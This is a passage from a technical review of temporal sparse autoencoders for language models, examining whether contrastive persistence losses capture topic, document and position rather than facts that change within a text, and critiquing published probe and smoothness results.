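| Position average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

All the averages are zero, so the position and context parts contain no information about the key, and the residual contains all of it. The split is less clean in real texts. If the key in the second story stayed in the kitchen, for example, the two stories would have different averages, and part of the key's location would count as context. Song and Zhong note that the residual is not negligible and contains information specific to individual tokens, but they did not study it closely. Their results show that topic or document is a strong, steady signal, but not how much state the residual holds.

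### Latents that change meaning with the text

Dense latents often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so each pair describes one line in the space of hidden states. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, Sun and colleagues found some pairs that stay active over long runs of tokens, and position does not explain the runs. Within a text, the active latent in a pair often changed when the main topic or entity did. For example, a pair at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

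Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair may work as a register, a fixed place where the model marks which of the current text's ideas is active. To test this, they had the model continue a text three times, once without interference and once with the hidden state pushed towards each member of the pair. A second language model then judged whether the continuation was more like the passages of that text where one member was active or those where the other was. For several pairs, the pushes that changed this judgment usually changed it in the intended direction.

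Sun and colleagues also repeated the judgement with active passages from other texts. For the eleven best pairs, the share of unclear verdicts rose from 2–5% to 53–80%. Some of this rise is unsurprising, since a continuation shares its subject with the text it continues, but a latent with a single stable meaning should have produced fewer unclear verdicts. They acknowledge that the pairs could still represent general properties that are hard to put into words.

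If the register interpretation is right, these latents come close to an evolving state, because the model updates them within a document, keeps them over many tokens, and changes its output when they change. However, they track the idea under discussion rather than a fact such as where the key is. They would also be easy to overlook, because someone labelling a latent by summarising its activity over many documents would find no common subject.

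### Facts that change within a text

Most of the evidence for evolving state comes from outside the work on SAEs. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) gave models a description of boxes and their contents, then a series of changes, such as moving an item from one box to another, and had them complete a sentence about what a box contained. Only boxes whose contents had changed tested whether a model could track state, because it could copy the answer for the others from the opening description. Of the models they tested without further training, only those also trained on large amounts of code did well on the changed boxes. Those models are now old, and the test was behavioural, so it shows that a model can work out the current state but not how its hidden states represent it.

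*Emergent World Representations* (Li et al., 2023) trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could read the contents of each square from the hidden states. To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues altered the hidden states until the probe decoded a different board. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for some boards that no legal game could reach. This satisfies all three parts of the definition of an evolving state, though in a network trained only on Othello.

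A follow-up shows why a temporal consistency loss may miss such a state. Li and colleagues had needed nonlinear probes to read the board as black and white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes were enough if the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Each move is one token and the players normally take turns, so a disc that stays black for twenty moves alternates between "mine" and "yours". The signal that encodes its color therefore reverses at almost every token, and a loss that compares adjacent tokens would penalize it.

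In ordinary language, a model may not need to carry a signal for a state at every token. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2024) studied texts that assign attributes to several people, such as the country where each one lives. The hidden states at a person's name and at the corresponding country contained matching tags, and swapping the tags made the model pair people with the wrong countries. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) used this mechanism to read whole statements from the hidden states. Its probes identify names and attributes at the tokens where they occur, then use the tags to decide which belong together. Though trained on simple templates, the probes also worked on short stories written from the same facts. The facts in these texts do not change, so the studies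 are better evidence of how a model stores a state than of how it updates one.

More recently, Park and colleagues (2025) studied structure that a model can learn only from the text in front of it. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, they assigned unrelated words to the points of a grid and gave models long random walks over it, written as lists of words. With enough context, the hidden states for the words became arranged in a way that resembled the grid. The grid's layout stays the same throughout the text, which makes it a property of the document once the model has learned it. The current position on the grid changes with every word, so the model has to keep updating it.

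The model might handle Mia's story the same way it handles the texts about people and countries. It might store the link between the key and the attic at the word "attic", leave it out of the hidden states for "She ate in the garden", and retrieve it through attention only when predicting the last word. It would then keep track of where the key is without any slowly changing signal for an SAE to find at the tokens in between.

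## Why would rewarding persistence favour topic, document and position?

Hidden states carry topic, source and position, and at least sometimes an evolving state, so a consistency objective could favour any of them. It favours signals that rarely change between paired tokens and that separate the pair well from the rest of the batch, as context features do.

### High-level variables that never change

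Bhalla and colleagues formally assume that the high-level variables $h_t$ stay constant through a text, so $h_t \approx h_{t'}$ for any two of its tokens $t$ and $t'$ (Assumption 1). The location of Mia's key breaks this assumption, since it differs before and after the word "attic". Elsewhere they make the weaker claim that meaning evolves smoothly over a text, but that doesn't fit the key's location either, which stays the same for several tokens and then changes in one step.

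The assumption draws on linguistics, particularly a 2004 model by Griffiths and colleagues that combines topics with syntax. In that model, a chain of word classes generates each sentence, and each class depends on the one before. Words in the "semantic" class come from a topic model, which treats a document as an unordered bag of words. As Bhalla and colleagues summarise the argument, different parts of a document have similar semantic content, while syntax depends mostly on nearby words.

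This is a good reason to expect topic to persist, but it is little evidence about state, because a bag of words leaves out the word order that determines state. "Mia moved the key from the kitchen to the attic" and "Mia moved the key from the attic to the kitchen" contain the same words, but the key ends up in different places. Assumption 1 is well suited to finding latents for the subject of a text, and becomes a problem only if we hope those latents might also track state.

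### Slow feature analysis

The idea of learning from slowness is much older than SAEs. Földiák (1991) proposed a rule in which a unit's recent activity affects what it learns next, so a unit that responds to a pattern in one place learns to respond to it in other places as the pattern moves. Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002) made slowness an explicit objective in slow feature analysis. Their reasoning came from vision. When an animal crosses the field of view, the light reaching any one point changes quickly, but the animal's identity stays the same. Outputs that vary slowly should therefore describe the animal rather than the changes in light at each point.

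For a sequence of inputs, slow feature analysis looks for outputs $y_j$ that minimise the average squared change from one step to the next:

$$\Delta(y_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y_{j,t} - y_{j,t-1})^2\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}[y_j] = 0, \quad \mathbb{E}[y_j^2] = 1, \quad \mathbb{E}[y_i y_j] = 0 \ \text{ for } i \neq j$$

The variance constraint rules out a constant output, and the last constraint stops two outputs from duplicating each other. Expanding the square gives $\Delta = 2(1 - \rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbouring values, so the objective ranks signals only by how closely each value resembles the previous one.

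Three signals illustrate this ranking for text. The first is on throughout every article about music and off in all other documents. The second is the token's position in a window of 256 tokens. The third is a binary state, such as whether a door is open, which changes with probability 0.02 at each token. After scaling each to a variance of one, the music signal has $\Delta = 0$, position has about 0.0002 and the door state has 0.08. A signal with no relation between neighbouring tokens has $\Delta = 2$. The door state is therefore far slower than anything tied to single words, but the context features are even slower. The music signal satisfies the variance constraint because the constraint applies to the whole training set, where only some documents are about music.

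According to *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (Klindt, Schott et al., 2020), almost all similar methods are variants of slow feature analysis that measure change by squared distance. The T-SAE instead uses a contrastive loss, which also depends on the other texts in the batch.

### The information that neighbouring tokens share

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced the InfoNCE loss and showed what it measures. Suppose that $c$ is a summary of the present, and that one of $N$ candidates really followed it while the others are random samples. The best possible classifier gives candidate $x_i$ the probability

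$$\frac{p(x_i \mid c)\,/\,p(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(x_j \mid c)\,/\,p(x_j)}$$

The ratio is large for a candidate that is likely after $c$ and unusual otherwise. A property that every text shares cancels out, and so does a property unrelated to $c$. What remains is the information that the two members of a pair share and that distinguishes them from the negatives. van den Oord and colleagues also proved that the loss puts a lower limit on this shared information:

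$$I(x; c) \geq \log N - \mathcal{L}_N$$

The mutual information $I(x; c)$ is how much knowing either $x$ or $c$ reduces uncertainty about the other. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, and one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities.

Suppose each text has one of 16 equally likely topics. Knowing the topic at one token narrows the topic at the next from 16 possibilities to one, which is worth $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. Exact position in a 256-token window narrows about 256 possibilities to one and is worth about 8 bits. A binary state that spends half its time at each value could be worth at most 1 bit. If it flips with probability 0.02, some uncertainty remains, and the shared information is

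$$1 + 0.02\log_2 0.02 + 0.98\log_2 0.98 \approx 0.86 \text{ bits}$$

The state loses only 0.14 bits by flipping. Most of its disadvantage comes from having just two values. If a key could be in any of 16 rooms and moved to a different one with probability 0.02, its location would contribute 3.78 bits, almost as much as the topic. The argument therefore doesn't show that a constant signal always has an advantage over a changing one.

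Rarity is a bigger problem, because most texts don't mention a key. If one document in a hundred had a key that was either upstairs or downstairs, the presence of the key, a context feature, would be worth 0.08 bits, while its location, which is state, would be worth only about 0.009. A general objective applied to a broad corpus such as the Pile therefore gives little reward for finding most of the particular facts that a model tracks.

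Pairing tokens that are further apart puts the state at a greater disadvantage. The door's value gives 0.86 bits of information about a token one step away, 0.29 bits at 12 steps and 0.10 bits at 24, while the topic gives 4 bits at every distance. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Supported Factorized Variational Autoencoder for Unsupervised Learning* (2020) suggests the same trade-off in speech, where nearby segments share content, such as being part of the same sound, while distant segments mainly share fixed properties of the speaker. The T-SAE variant that pairs tokens up to 24 positions apart should therefore favour topic more than the standard version does.

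The number of shared bits only partly predicts what the T-SAE will favour, though, because its loss can't use all shared information. van den Oord and colleagues scored candidates with a learned matrix, which can match "position 40" with "position 41", or a disc that is "mine" with one that is "yours" a move later. The T-SAE instead compares the latents at both tokens directly by cosine similarity, so its loss rewards a signal only if the latents represent it the same way at both. It would not reward a separate latent for every exact position, even though exact position provides 8 bits. It would reward a latent that is active over a block of positions, since neighbouring tokens usually fall in the same block.

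### What identifiability theorems prove

The bits show which signals help lower the loss, but not what a fully trained encoder would contain. Identifiability theorems address this by giving conditions under which the data and the objective together determine the hidden variables behind the data. The closest result is in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021), which studies encoders trained on pairs of altered images.

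They divide the variables behind an image into content, which is always identical in the two members of a pair, and style, which may differ. Their strongest theorem concerns an encoder $g$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \rVert_2^2\big] - H(g(x))$$

where $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ are the pair and $H$ is the entropy of the encoder's output, a measure of how widely it spreads over its range. A contrastive loss with very many negatives approximates this objective. The theorem shows that the output of a perfect encoder contains all of the content and none of the style. The proof works by contradiction. If the output depended on a style variable, the two outputs would sometimes differ, and the loss would be above its minimum.

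In text, this works against recovering evolving state. Topic and source are identical at adjacent tokens, so they count as content. Whether a door is open counts as style if it changes between even 2% of paired tokens, and a perfect encoder would discard that information.

However, the theorem relies on several conditions that a T-SAE doesn't meet. The underlying variables must be continuous, and a smooth, reversible function must turn them into the observed data. Every style variable must have some chance of changing, and the encoder must have exactly as many outputs as there are content variables. The theorem's encoder discards the door, even though it still carries 0.86 bits, because there is no spare output to hold it, whereas a T-SAE has more than 3,000 high-level latents. The theorem doesn't cover position, because it requires small random changes around the old value and position always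 rises by exactly one.

The guarantee also covers the content only as a whole. The encoder can mix topic with writing style in any reversible way, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a separate latent for each.

In a simulation with five content and five style variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues predicted content from the trained encoder's output with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00. The $R^2$ for style was 0.07 when style was independent of content, but 0.80 when style depended on content. The same could happen in text. Children's stories may put keys in kitchens more often than tax guides do, so a probe could predict a key's location from latents that encode only the kind of text.

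### Static noise in video

Predictive objectives can favour what doesn't change, as research on video has shown. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal and colleagues (2022) trained joint-embedding predictive architectures on short videos of a dot moving over a noisy background. These models encode each frame as a vector and learn to predict the next frame's vector, without having to reproduce pixels. The dot moved at every step. The background noise also changed at every frame in one condition, while in the other it stayed fixed within each video and differed only between videos.

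They then trained a linear probe to read the dot's position from the vectors. The joint-embedding models worked well with changing noise but failed with fixed noise, even with a million training videos and separate tuning for each noise level. Models trained to reconstruct the frames worked with both kinds of noise as long as the noise was no more than 1.5 times as bright as the dot. Replacing the noise with a second dot that never moved caused a similar failure, so the problem wasn't specific to noise.

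Sobal and colleagues attribute the result to a simple solution to the training problem, in which the encoder copies the fixed background and ignores the dot. The next vector is then always the same as the current one, so the prediction is perfect. The vectors still differ between videos, which satisfies the part of the objective that prevents collapse. *H-JEPA* (2026) points out that this proof shows only that such an encoder reaches zero loss, not that the objective prefers it to others. The experiments are better evidence of a preference, since training repeatedly produced encoders from which the probe couldn't recover the dot.

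A fixed background is analogous to the topic or source of a document. The comparison is limited because these models learned their encoders from scratch and, unlike a T-SAE, had no reconstruction term.

### Changing what counts as a negative

If a signal is useful only because it separates a pair from the negatives, it should stop being useful when the negatives share it. The standard T-SAE takes its negatives from shuffled pairs, so they nearly always come from other documents and other positions. Negatives from the same document would make topic and source useless, and negatives from the same position in other documents would make position useless.

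| Signal | Bits with negatives from anywhere | From the same document | From the same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, 16 values | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Exact position, 256 tokens | about 8 | about 8 | 0 |
| Binary state, flips with probability 0.02 | 0.86 | up to 0.86 | 0.86 |

Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, tested both kinds of negatives on video. The usual method in their field takes negatives from other videos at the same time step, which corresponds to the last column. They repeated the moving-dot experiment with these negatives and found the same failure. The probe's error rose to about the level of random guessing as fixed noise grew stronger. When they took the negatives from other moments of the same video, the error stayed close to that of an encoder trained directly on the dot's position.

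They found the same pattern in recordings of a swinging pendulum. Without added noise, a two-dimensional encoding arranged the frames in a ring according to the pendulum's angle. Adding fixed noise broke the ring into one cluster per video, and using negatives from the same video restored the ring.

The remedy worked least well when the noise changed about once per video. Such noise is steady enough to help prediction but varies enough within a video to distinguish a frame from its negatives. Longer videos reduced the error but did not remove it. A long conversation that changes topic presents the same problem. Gulati and Nemenman also note that each video must cover a good range of the system's possible states. Likewise, an encoder can't learn about where keys are from a story in which the key never moves.

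A more serious obstacle to using this remedy on text is that a language model's hidden states contain position. Nothing in the moving-dot images reveals how much of the video has passed, so the encoder couldn't use time to tell frames apart. With negatives from the same document, position would be by far the most useful signal, and the high-level latents might encode position instead of topic.

Negatives cannot exactly match both document and position, because each position in a document holds only one token. Choosing negatives from nearby positions in the same document would weaken the position signal, but it would also weaken the state signal. In the earlier example, the door has the same value at two tokens sixteen positions apart 76% of the time.

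One could avoid this by writing two versions of a text that differ in a single fact, like the attic and cellar versions of Mia's story, and using each as the negative for the other. That would reward only what depends on the changed word. But someone would have to choose in advance which facts to vary, which loses some of the benefit of using an SAE to find things nobody thought to look for.

Experiments on speech give some idea of how much the negatives matter in less artificial data. Van den Oord and colleagues trained encoders on recordings from 251 speakers, then tested how accurately a linear classifier could identify which of 41 speech sounds was present. The speaker's voice, like a topic, stays constant through a recording while the sounds change.

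| Source of negatives | Accuracy on speech sounds |
|---|---|
| Recordings of all speakers, including the current recording | 64.6% |
| Recordings of all speakers, excluding the current recording | 57.3% |
| Recordings of the same speaker, including the current one | 65.5% |
| Recordings of the same speaker, excluding the current one | 64.6% |
| The current recording only | 65.2% |

Accuracy dropped only when every negative came from a different recording and most came from a different speaker, so the voice alone was usually enough to rule them out. This arrangement is the closest to a T-SAE's. Accuracy fell by about seven points to 57.3%, still well above the 39.7% from standard acoustic features. In natural data, then, a constant signal can weaken what an encoder learns about a changing one without removing it.

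A brief search found no language-model SAE trained with same-document negatives. The closest work is *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, whose negatives include patches from the same clip and from other clips, but it doesn't compare the two kinds of negative.

### Room for more than one signal

An encoder can represent several signals at once. Using the output of the speech encoder trained with negatives from all speakers, a classifier identified the speaker 97.4% of the time and the speech sounds 64.6% of the time. Topic, exact position and a binary state total about 13 bits, and even four active latents from a group of 3,000 could represent far more. The argument from shared information therefore establishes which signals the objective favours over others, but this order matters only if something makes the signals compete.

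Sometimes features do compete. von Kügelgen and colleagues trained an encoder with eight outputs on pairs of small crops from pictures of 3D objects. The outputs predicted the background's colour perfectly, but a classifier using them to identify which of seven objects was in the picture had an accuracy of 0.14, the same as guessing. When they also distorted the colours of each crop at random, accuracy on the object rose to 1.00 and the $R^2$ for background colour fell to 0.02. The original crops had contained enough information to identify the object, but the encoder hadn't learned it because colour was enough to match the pairs.

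In a T-SAE, cosine similarity creates competition of its own. When several high-level latents are active, each one affects how alike two texts look overall. For a large batch, the amount by which the contrastive loss falls below chance, in one direction, is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[s_{\text{match}}]}{\tau} - \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,s_{\text{other}}/\tau}\big]$$

where $s_{\text{match}}$ is the similarity within a pair, $s_{\text{other}}$ is the similarity to an unrelated token, and $\tau$ is the temperature ($\tau = 1$ in the published T-SAE). Suppose there is one latent for each of 16 topics, one for each of 16 equal blocks of positions, and one for each value of a binary state, and that all active latents are equally strong. With topic alone, for example, a pair always matches and an unrelated token matches one time in 16, so the published loss falls by $1 - \log(e/16 + 15/16) = 0.90$ nats.

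| Signals in the high-level latents | Fall below chance, no temperature | Temperature of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.90 | 2.77 |
| Position in blocks | 0.84 | 2.18 |
| State | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Topic and position | 0.89 | 5.06 |
| Topic and state | 0.67 | 3.26 |
| Topic, position and state | 0.74 | 5.08 |

Without a temperature, topic alone achieves about nine tenths of the largest possible fall in the loss. Adding the state then raises the loss, because two unrelated texts have the same value half the time and so look more alike. The published loss would therefore push a common binary state out of the high-level group even if the group had room for it. With a temperature of 0.1, as in the version that Wang and colleagues trained, adding the state to topic lowers the loss, but it makes almost no difference once position is also included.

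These figures depend on the made-up signals. A state with 16 values would score nearly as well as topic, and training could make the state's latents weaker than the others instead of switching them off. Still, the figures show that the temperature can determine whether the contrastive loss rewards or penalises a state.

The reconstruction objective counteracts this preference. The high-level group has to rebuild as much of the hidden state as it can, so a signal's importance depends on how much of the hidden state's variation it accounts for, not how slowly it changes. Leaving out a state that the model writes strongly into the residual stream would increase reconstruction error considerably. The low-level group can also hold such a state, since no term there rewards persistence. A T-SAE might therefore represent the key's location in its low-level latents, where someone looking for persistent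 features would be less likely to search.

*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* reports that adding a temporal loss lowered the share of variance the SAE explained from 0.454 to 0.320, while the correlation between a latent's activations in neighbouring frames rose only from 0.277 to 0.299. A Matryoshka version tuned for consistency reached a correlation of 0.462 but explained only 0.281 of the variance. The original video representation had a correlation of 0.435, which suggests that a strong enough reward can make latents steadier than the representation they are supposed to describe. The comparison is rough, because the SAE's correlation is averaged over latents and the representation's over the entries of a vector.

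### Objectives that expect change

Other objectives use temporal structure without assuming that important variables stay constant. Time-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced in 2016, divides a series into segments and trains a network to tell which segment each sample came from. It assumes that the statistics of the underlying variables differ between segments. Signals that stay constant over the whole series, such as the topic and source of a single document, would not help with this task. Position would again be enough, because a token's distance into the text determines its segment.

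Klindt and colleagues start from a different observation. They measured how the position and size of objects changed between frames in more than 300,000 examples from natural video, and found that most changes were very small while a few were large. They call such changes sparse transitions and describe them with the prior

$$p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}) \propto \exp\!\big(-\lambda\,\lvert z_t - z_{t-1}\rvert^{\alpha}\big)$$

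for each variable $z$. The exponent $\alpha$ determines which kinds of change are expensive. Slow feature analysis corresponds to $\alpha = 2$, where one jump of size 1 costs ten times as much as ten steps of size 0.1. At $\alpha = 1$ they cost the same, and below 1 the single jump is cheaper. The video data fitted $\alpha \approx 0.5$ best, though Klindt and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ in their own model because it made the mathematics simpler.

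This would suit a key that stays in the kitchen for a while and then moves to the attic. With every signal scaled from 0 to 1, the total penalty over a 256-token text is as follows.

| Exponent $\alpha$ | Topic | Position | Binary state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.004 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 16 | 5.1 |

The penalty on the state is the same under every exponent, since the state changes about five times, each time by the full amount. Position changes slightly at every token, so its penalty is close to zero at $\alpha = 2$ but large at 0.5. A sufficiently sparse prior could therefore favour state over position. It can't favour state over topic, because the prior doesn't require change and a signal that never changes has no penalty under any exponent.

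Klindt and colleagues prove a stronger theorem than the one about content and style. If the model's assumptions hold exactly and $\alpha$ is below 2, the data determine each underlying variable separately, apart from its order and sign. That is closer to what researchers want from an SAE, where each latent should correspond to one thing. But the theorem assumes that the variables are independent and that each changes over time in the same sparse way. Topic doesn't change within most documents, and the facts in a story depend on one another. For example, if Mia is carrying the key, it moves whenever she does.

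Bhalla and colleagues mention both approaches as forerunners of the T-SAE, but their main ablations still reward similarity between tokens. None of the SAE studies described here replaces that reward with time-contrastive learning or a sparse-transition prior, so we don't know whether either would help recover state from a language model's hidden states.

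## What have dictionaries trained with this reward been found to contain?

If slowness and shared information determine what a contrastive loss favours, a T-SAE's high-level latents should mostly describe the kind of text a token comes from. Bhalla and colleagues examined trained T-SAEs with probes, smoothness measures, spliced texts and a human preference dataset, and the results largely fit that expectation. The results don't show whether the latents also track evolving state, because no test used a label for a fact that changes within a text.

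### Probes for category, question and part of speech

MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Bhalla and colleagues encoded the last 20 tokens of each question and gave every token three labels.

| Name in the study | Label | Over the 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The question's category, such as "Professional Medicine" | Constant |
| Context | The question's ID | Constant |
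| Syntax | The word's part of speech, assigned by a language-processing program | Changes from word to word |

They then trained probes to predict each label from the latents at one token. Sparse probes could use only 1, 5, 10 or 20 latents, selected by how much their average activation differed between tokens with and without the label. A dense probe could use the whole dictionary.

Probes on the T-SAE were clearly better than probes on the Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs at predicting category and question, and about as good at predicting part of speech. Bhalla and colleagues plot these accuracies but don't give the values, so the exact gains are unclear. They report the same pattern for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and on two other text datasets, Wikipedia and FineFineWeb (web pages sorted by domain).

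Some of the gain may come just from latents being active more consistently within a text. Suppose a Matryoshka SAE has a latent for medicine that is active at 5 of the 20 tokens in every medical question and never elsewhere. A probe on that latent would recognise a quarter of the medical tokens. If the same latent in a T-SAE were active at 15 of the 20, the probe would recognise three quarters. The steadier latent is more useful to someone reading a text token by token, but both latents represent the same content.

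Category and ID stay the same throughout a question, so probing for them cannot show whether a dictionary represents evolving state. For Mia's story, these labels might be "children's fiction" and "story 17", which would both hold for all 33 tokens while the key moved from the kitchen to the attic. A dictionary with no latent for the key's location could predict them perfectly. Part of speech changes within a question but doesn't persist, so it cannot test for evolving state either.

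The ID probe also measures almost exactly what the contrastive loss rewards. It can only identify questions that had some tokens in its training data, so its accuracy depends on how much the tokens of one question resemble each other and differ from those of other questions.

When Bhalla and colleagues probed the two groups separately, they could predict category and ID better from the high-level group than from the other. They report in an appendix that part-of-speech information was spread equally over both. The separation is therefore lopsided, with subject matter concentrated in the high-level group and grammar present in both. This follows from the Matryoshka loss, which makes the high-level group reconstruct the whole hidden state, including what the current word contributes. In the plain Matryoshka SAE, nearly all the information the probes could use was in the inner group.

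The study also includes two-dimensional t-SNE maps, which place similar vectors close together. For Pythia, tokens cluster by category and question in maps of the T-SAE's high-level latents, and by part of speech in maps of its low-level latents or of a Matryoshka SAE's latents. A T-SAE for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained for only a fifth of the usual number of steps, gave similar maps.

### Reconstruction and smoothness

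The contrastive loss cost little in reconstruction. To measure smoothness, Bhalla and colleagues take each latent that is active somewhere in a text and find its largest change between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the hidden state:

$$\max_t \frac{\lvert f_j(x_t) - f_j(x_{t-1}) \rvert}{\lVert x_t - x_{t-1} \rVert_2}$$

They average this over the active latents and then over texts. A lower score means smoother latents.

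| Model | SAE | Variance explained | Smoothness, all latents | High-level or inner group | Other latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | T-SAE | 94% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| | Matryoshka | 95% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| | BatchTopK | 95% | 0.13 | | |
| Gemma-2-2B | T-SAE | 75% | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| | Matryoshka | 75% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| | BatchTopK | 76% | 0.13 | | |

The T-SAE's dictionary as a whole is about as smooth as the others. The loss made the high-level group smoother. On Pythia, the low-level group was rougher than either part of the Matryoshka SAE, while on Gemma it had the same score as the Matryoshka SAE's inner group.

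The T-SAE's latents were no easier to explain than those of the other dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues had a language model describe each latent from examples, then tested how well the description predicted where the latent was active. On Pythia the T-SAE scored 0.81, against 0.83 for Matryoshka and 0.85 for BatchTopK, and on Gemma all three scored 0.83. The T-SAE was also no better at avoiding absorption, where a specific latent such as "Lily" takes over cases that belong to a general one. Its average absorption score was 0.24, against 0.22 for Matryoshka. Bhalla and colleagues write that the T-SAE has fewer split latents, but their table shows more, 2.19 against 1.96, with a spread far larger than the difference.

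The smoothness score depends on a latent's largest jump, which makes it a poor measure of persistence. For example, one latent might jump from 0 to 3, stay there for 50 tokens and drop back to 0, while another rises to 3 for only one token. If the hidden state changes equally at the jumps, both latents get the same score. The score also depends on scale, so halving all of a latent's activations halves its score.

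An appendix adds three measures that don't depend on scale. It appears to use the Gemma SAEs, since the scores for largest jump match.

| Measure | T-SAE, high-level group | Matryoshka, inner group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest jump | 0.10 | 0.15 | −33% |
| Fourier | 0.75 | 0.77 | −3% |
| Wavelet | 3.85 | 7.94 | −52% |
| Multiscale | 3.17 | 5.87 | −46% |

The wavelet measure averages neighbouring activations in pairs, three times, and compares the variation lost with the variation that remains. The multiscale measure compares a latent's variance before and after averaging over eight tokens. Three rounds of pairwise averaging also cover eight tokens, so both wide gaps are differences in steadiness over about eight tokens, which is shorter than many sentences.

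The Fourier measure breaks a latent's activations into oscillations of different speeds and divides the power in the faster half by the power in the slower half. The ratio is 1 for a latent active at a single token, about 0.22 for one equally active at two neighbouring tokens, and close to zero for one that varies slowly. An average of 0.75 would therefore mean that a large share of the active latents in the high-level group activate in brief spikes. But a Fourier transform of real numbers has two mirror-image halves. If the calculation compared those halves, the ratio would be close to 1 for any latent active in only a small part of the text, and the narrow gap would be uninformative.

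### How the choice of pair and split changes the contents

Bhalla and colleagues also trained variants of the T-SAE on Pythia and probed them with five latents. The figures are changes from the default T-SAE, which pairs adjacent tokens and has 20% of its latents in the high-level group.

| Variant | Variance explained | Smoothness, high-level group | Category | Question ID | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
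| Random earlier token, up to 24 back | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| 50% high-level | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| 10% high-level | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Squared difference, no contrast | +0.01 | +0.07 | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

The table has no error estimates, so changes of 0.01 or 0.02 may mean nothing.

Pairing more distant tokens hardly changed accuracy on the category but raised accuracy on the individual question by 0.11. According to the argument from shared information, it should have favoured topic. The negatives help explain this result because they include other texts on the same subject, and only something specific to a text can separate a pair from those. The distances may also matter, because pairs up to 24 tokens apart cover the entire 20-token stretch that the probe used.

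This variant reconstructs as well as the default, and its high-level group is equally smooth. But a five-latent probe on one of the two dictionaries is 11 points better at recognising the question, and 10 points worse at recognising a part of speech, than on the other. Reconstruction and smoothness are therefore weak evidence of which persistent signals a dictionary contains.

Replacing the contrastive loss with the squared-difference penalty lowered accuracy on both constant labels. It also raised the high-level group's roughness score from 0.09 to about 0.16, above the Matryoshka SAE's 0.12. It is unclear why a penalty on change would do this. The lower accuracy fits the idea that comparison with other texts causes the latents to encode topic and document identity.

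A researcher chooses both the pairing distance and the size of the high-level group, and changing either can shift probe results by about a tenth. Luo and colleagues object to this kind of design, arguing that deciding in advance which latents should carry lasting information biases what the SAE learns. Bhalla and colleagues partly agree, since they advise choosing pairs to suit the intended use. All SAEs require similar choices, including dictionary size and the number of active latents, so having to make them isn't a strong objection in itself.

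The objection applies more strongly to the names "semantic" and "syntactic" that Bhalla and colleagues give the two groups. They chose that division before training, and their probes looked for two constant properties of a text and one property of words. The ablations show that the division shifts with the settings. It also has no obvious place for a fact such as the key's location. A latent for that fact would look like leftover detail if it fell in the low-level group and would count as semantic if it fell in the high-level group, where no one would notice that the location had changed.

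### Texts with sudden changes of subject

Bhalla and colleagues came closer to testing how latents respond to change by joining four passages end to end: a biology question about a herbicide, a letter that Charles Darwin wrote in 1832, a Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question about abelian groups. They plotted the eight most active latents of the Gemma T-SAE at every token. Different latents switched on and off near the joins, and their activations were fairly smooth within each passage, though some rose and fell with each answer option in the biology question.

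The comparison SAEs' latents were noisier or stayed active throughout. A second text consisted of passages from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and the Bhagavad Gita in English. The top Matryoshka latents were active in all three passages, while the top T-SAE latents changed with the passage. One of the T-SAE latents active in the Gita was described as "Worship and spiritual practices".

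These plots show that the strongest T-SAE latents can follow a change of subject, which a latent tied to one document in the training data could not do. But the source, period and format of the writing usually change along with the subject at a join, and the plots don't show which of the four a latent follows. The latent most active in the *Animal Farm* article was described as "Historical literature and academic writing", which could refer to the subject or the style.

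Some latents stayed active after the join, in passages unrelated to the earlier subject. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model may retain past context and that the T-SAE reveals this. The architecture partly supports this idea, because a T-SAE has no memory of its own and so a latent can stay active only because of something in the current hidden state.

The latent may also be broader than its description and respond to something in the later passage. Running the later passage alone would be an easy check. If the latent is still active, it isn't retaining anything from before the join. Bhalla and colleagues don't report this check.

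Even true retention would be weak evidence of evolving state. A latent that still signals biology during the *Animal Farm* article, like the latent for "this text has mentioned an attic", may accurately record what came earlier but doesn't track what is true now.

### Preference data and the length of responses

Bhalla and colleagues also applied the T-SAE to Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which contains pairs of chatbot responses labeled with the one a human rater preferred. In the part of the dataset about harmful requests, they averaged each latent's activation over each response and looked for the latents that differed most between rejected and chosen responses.

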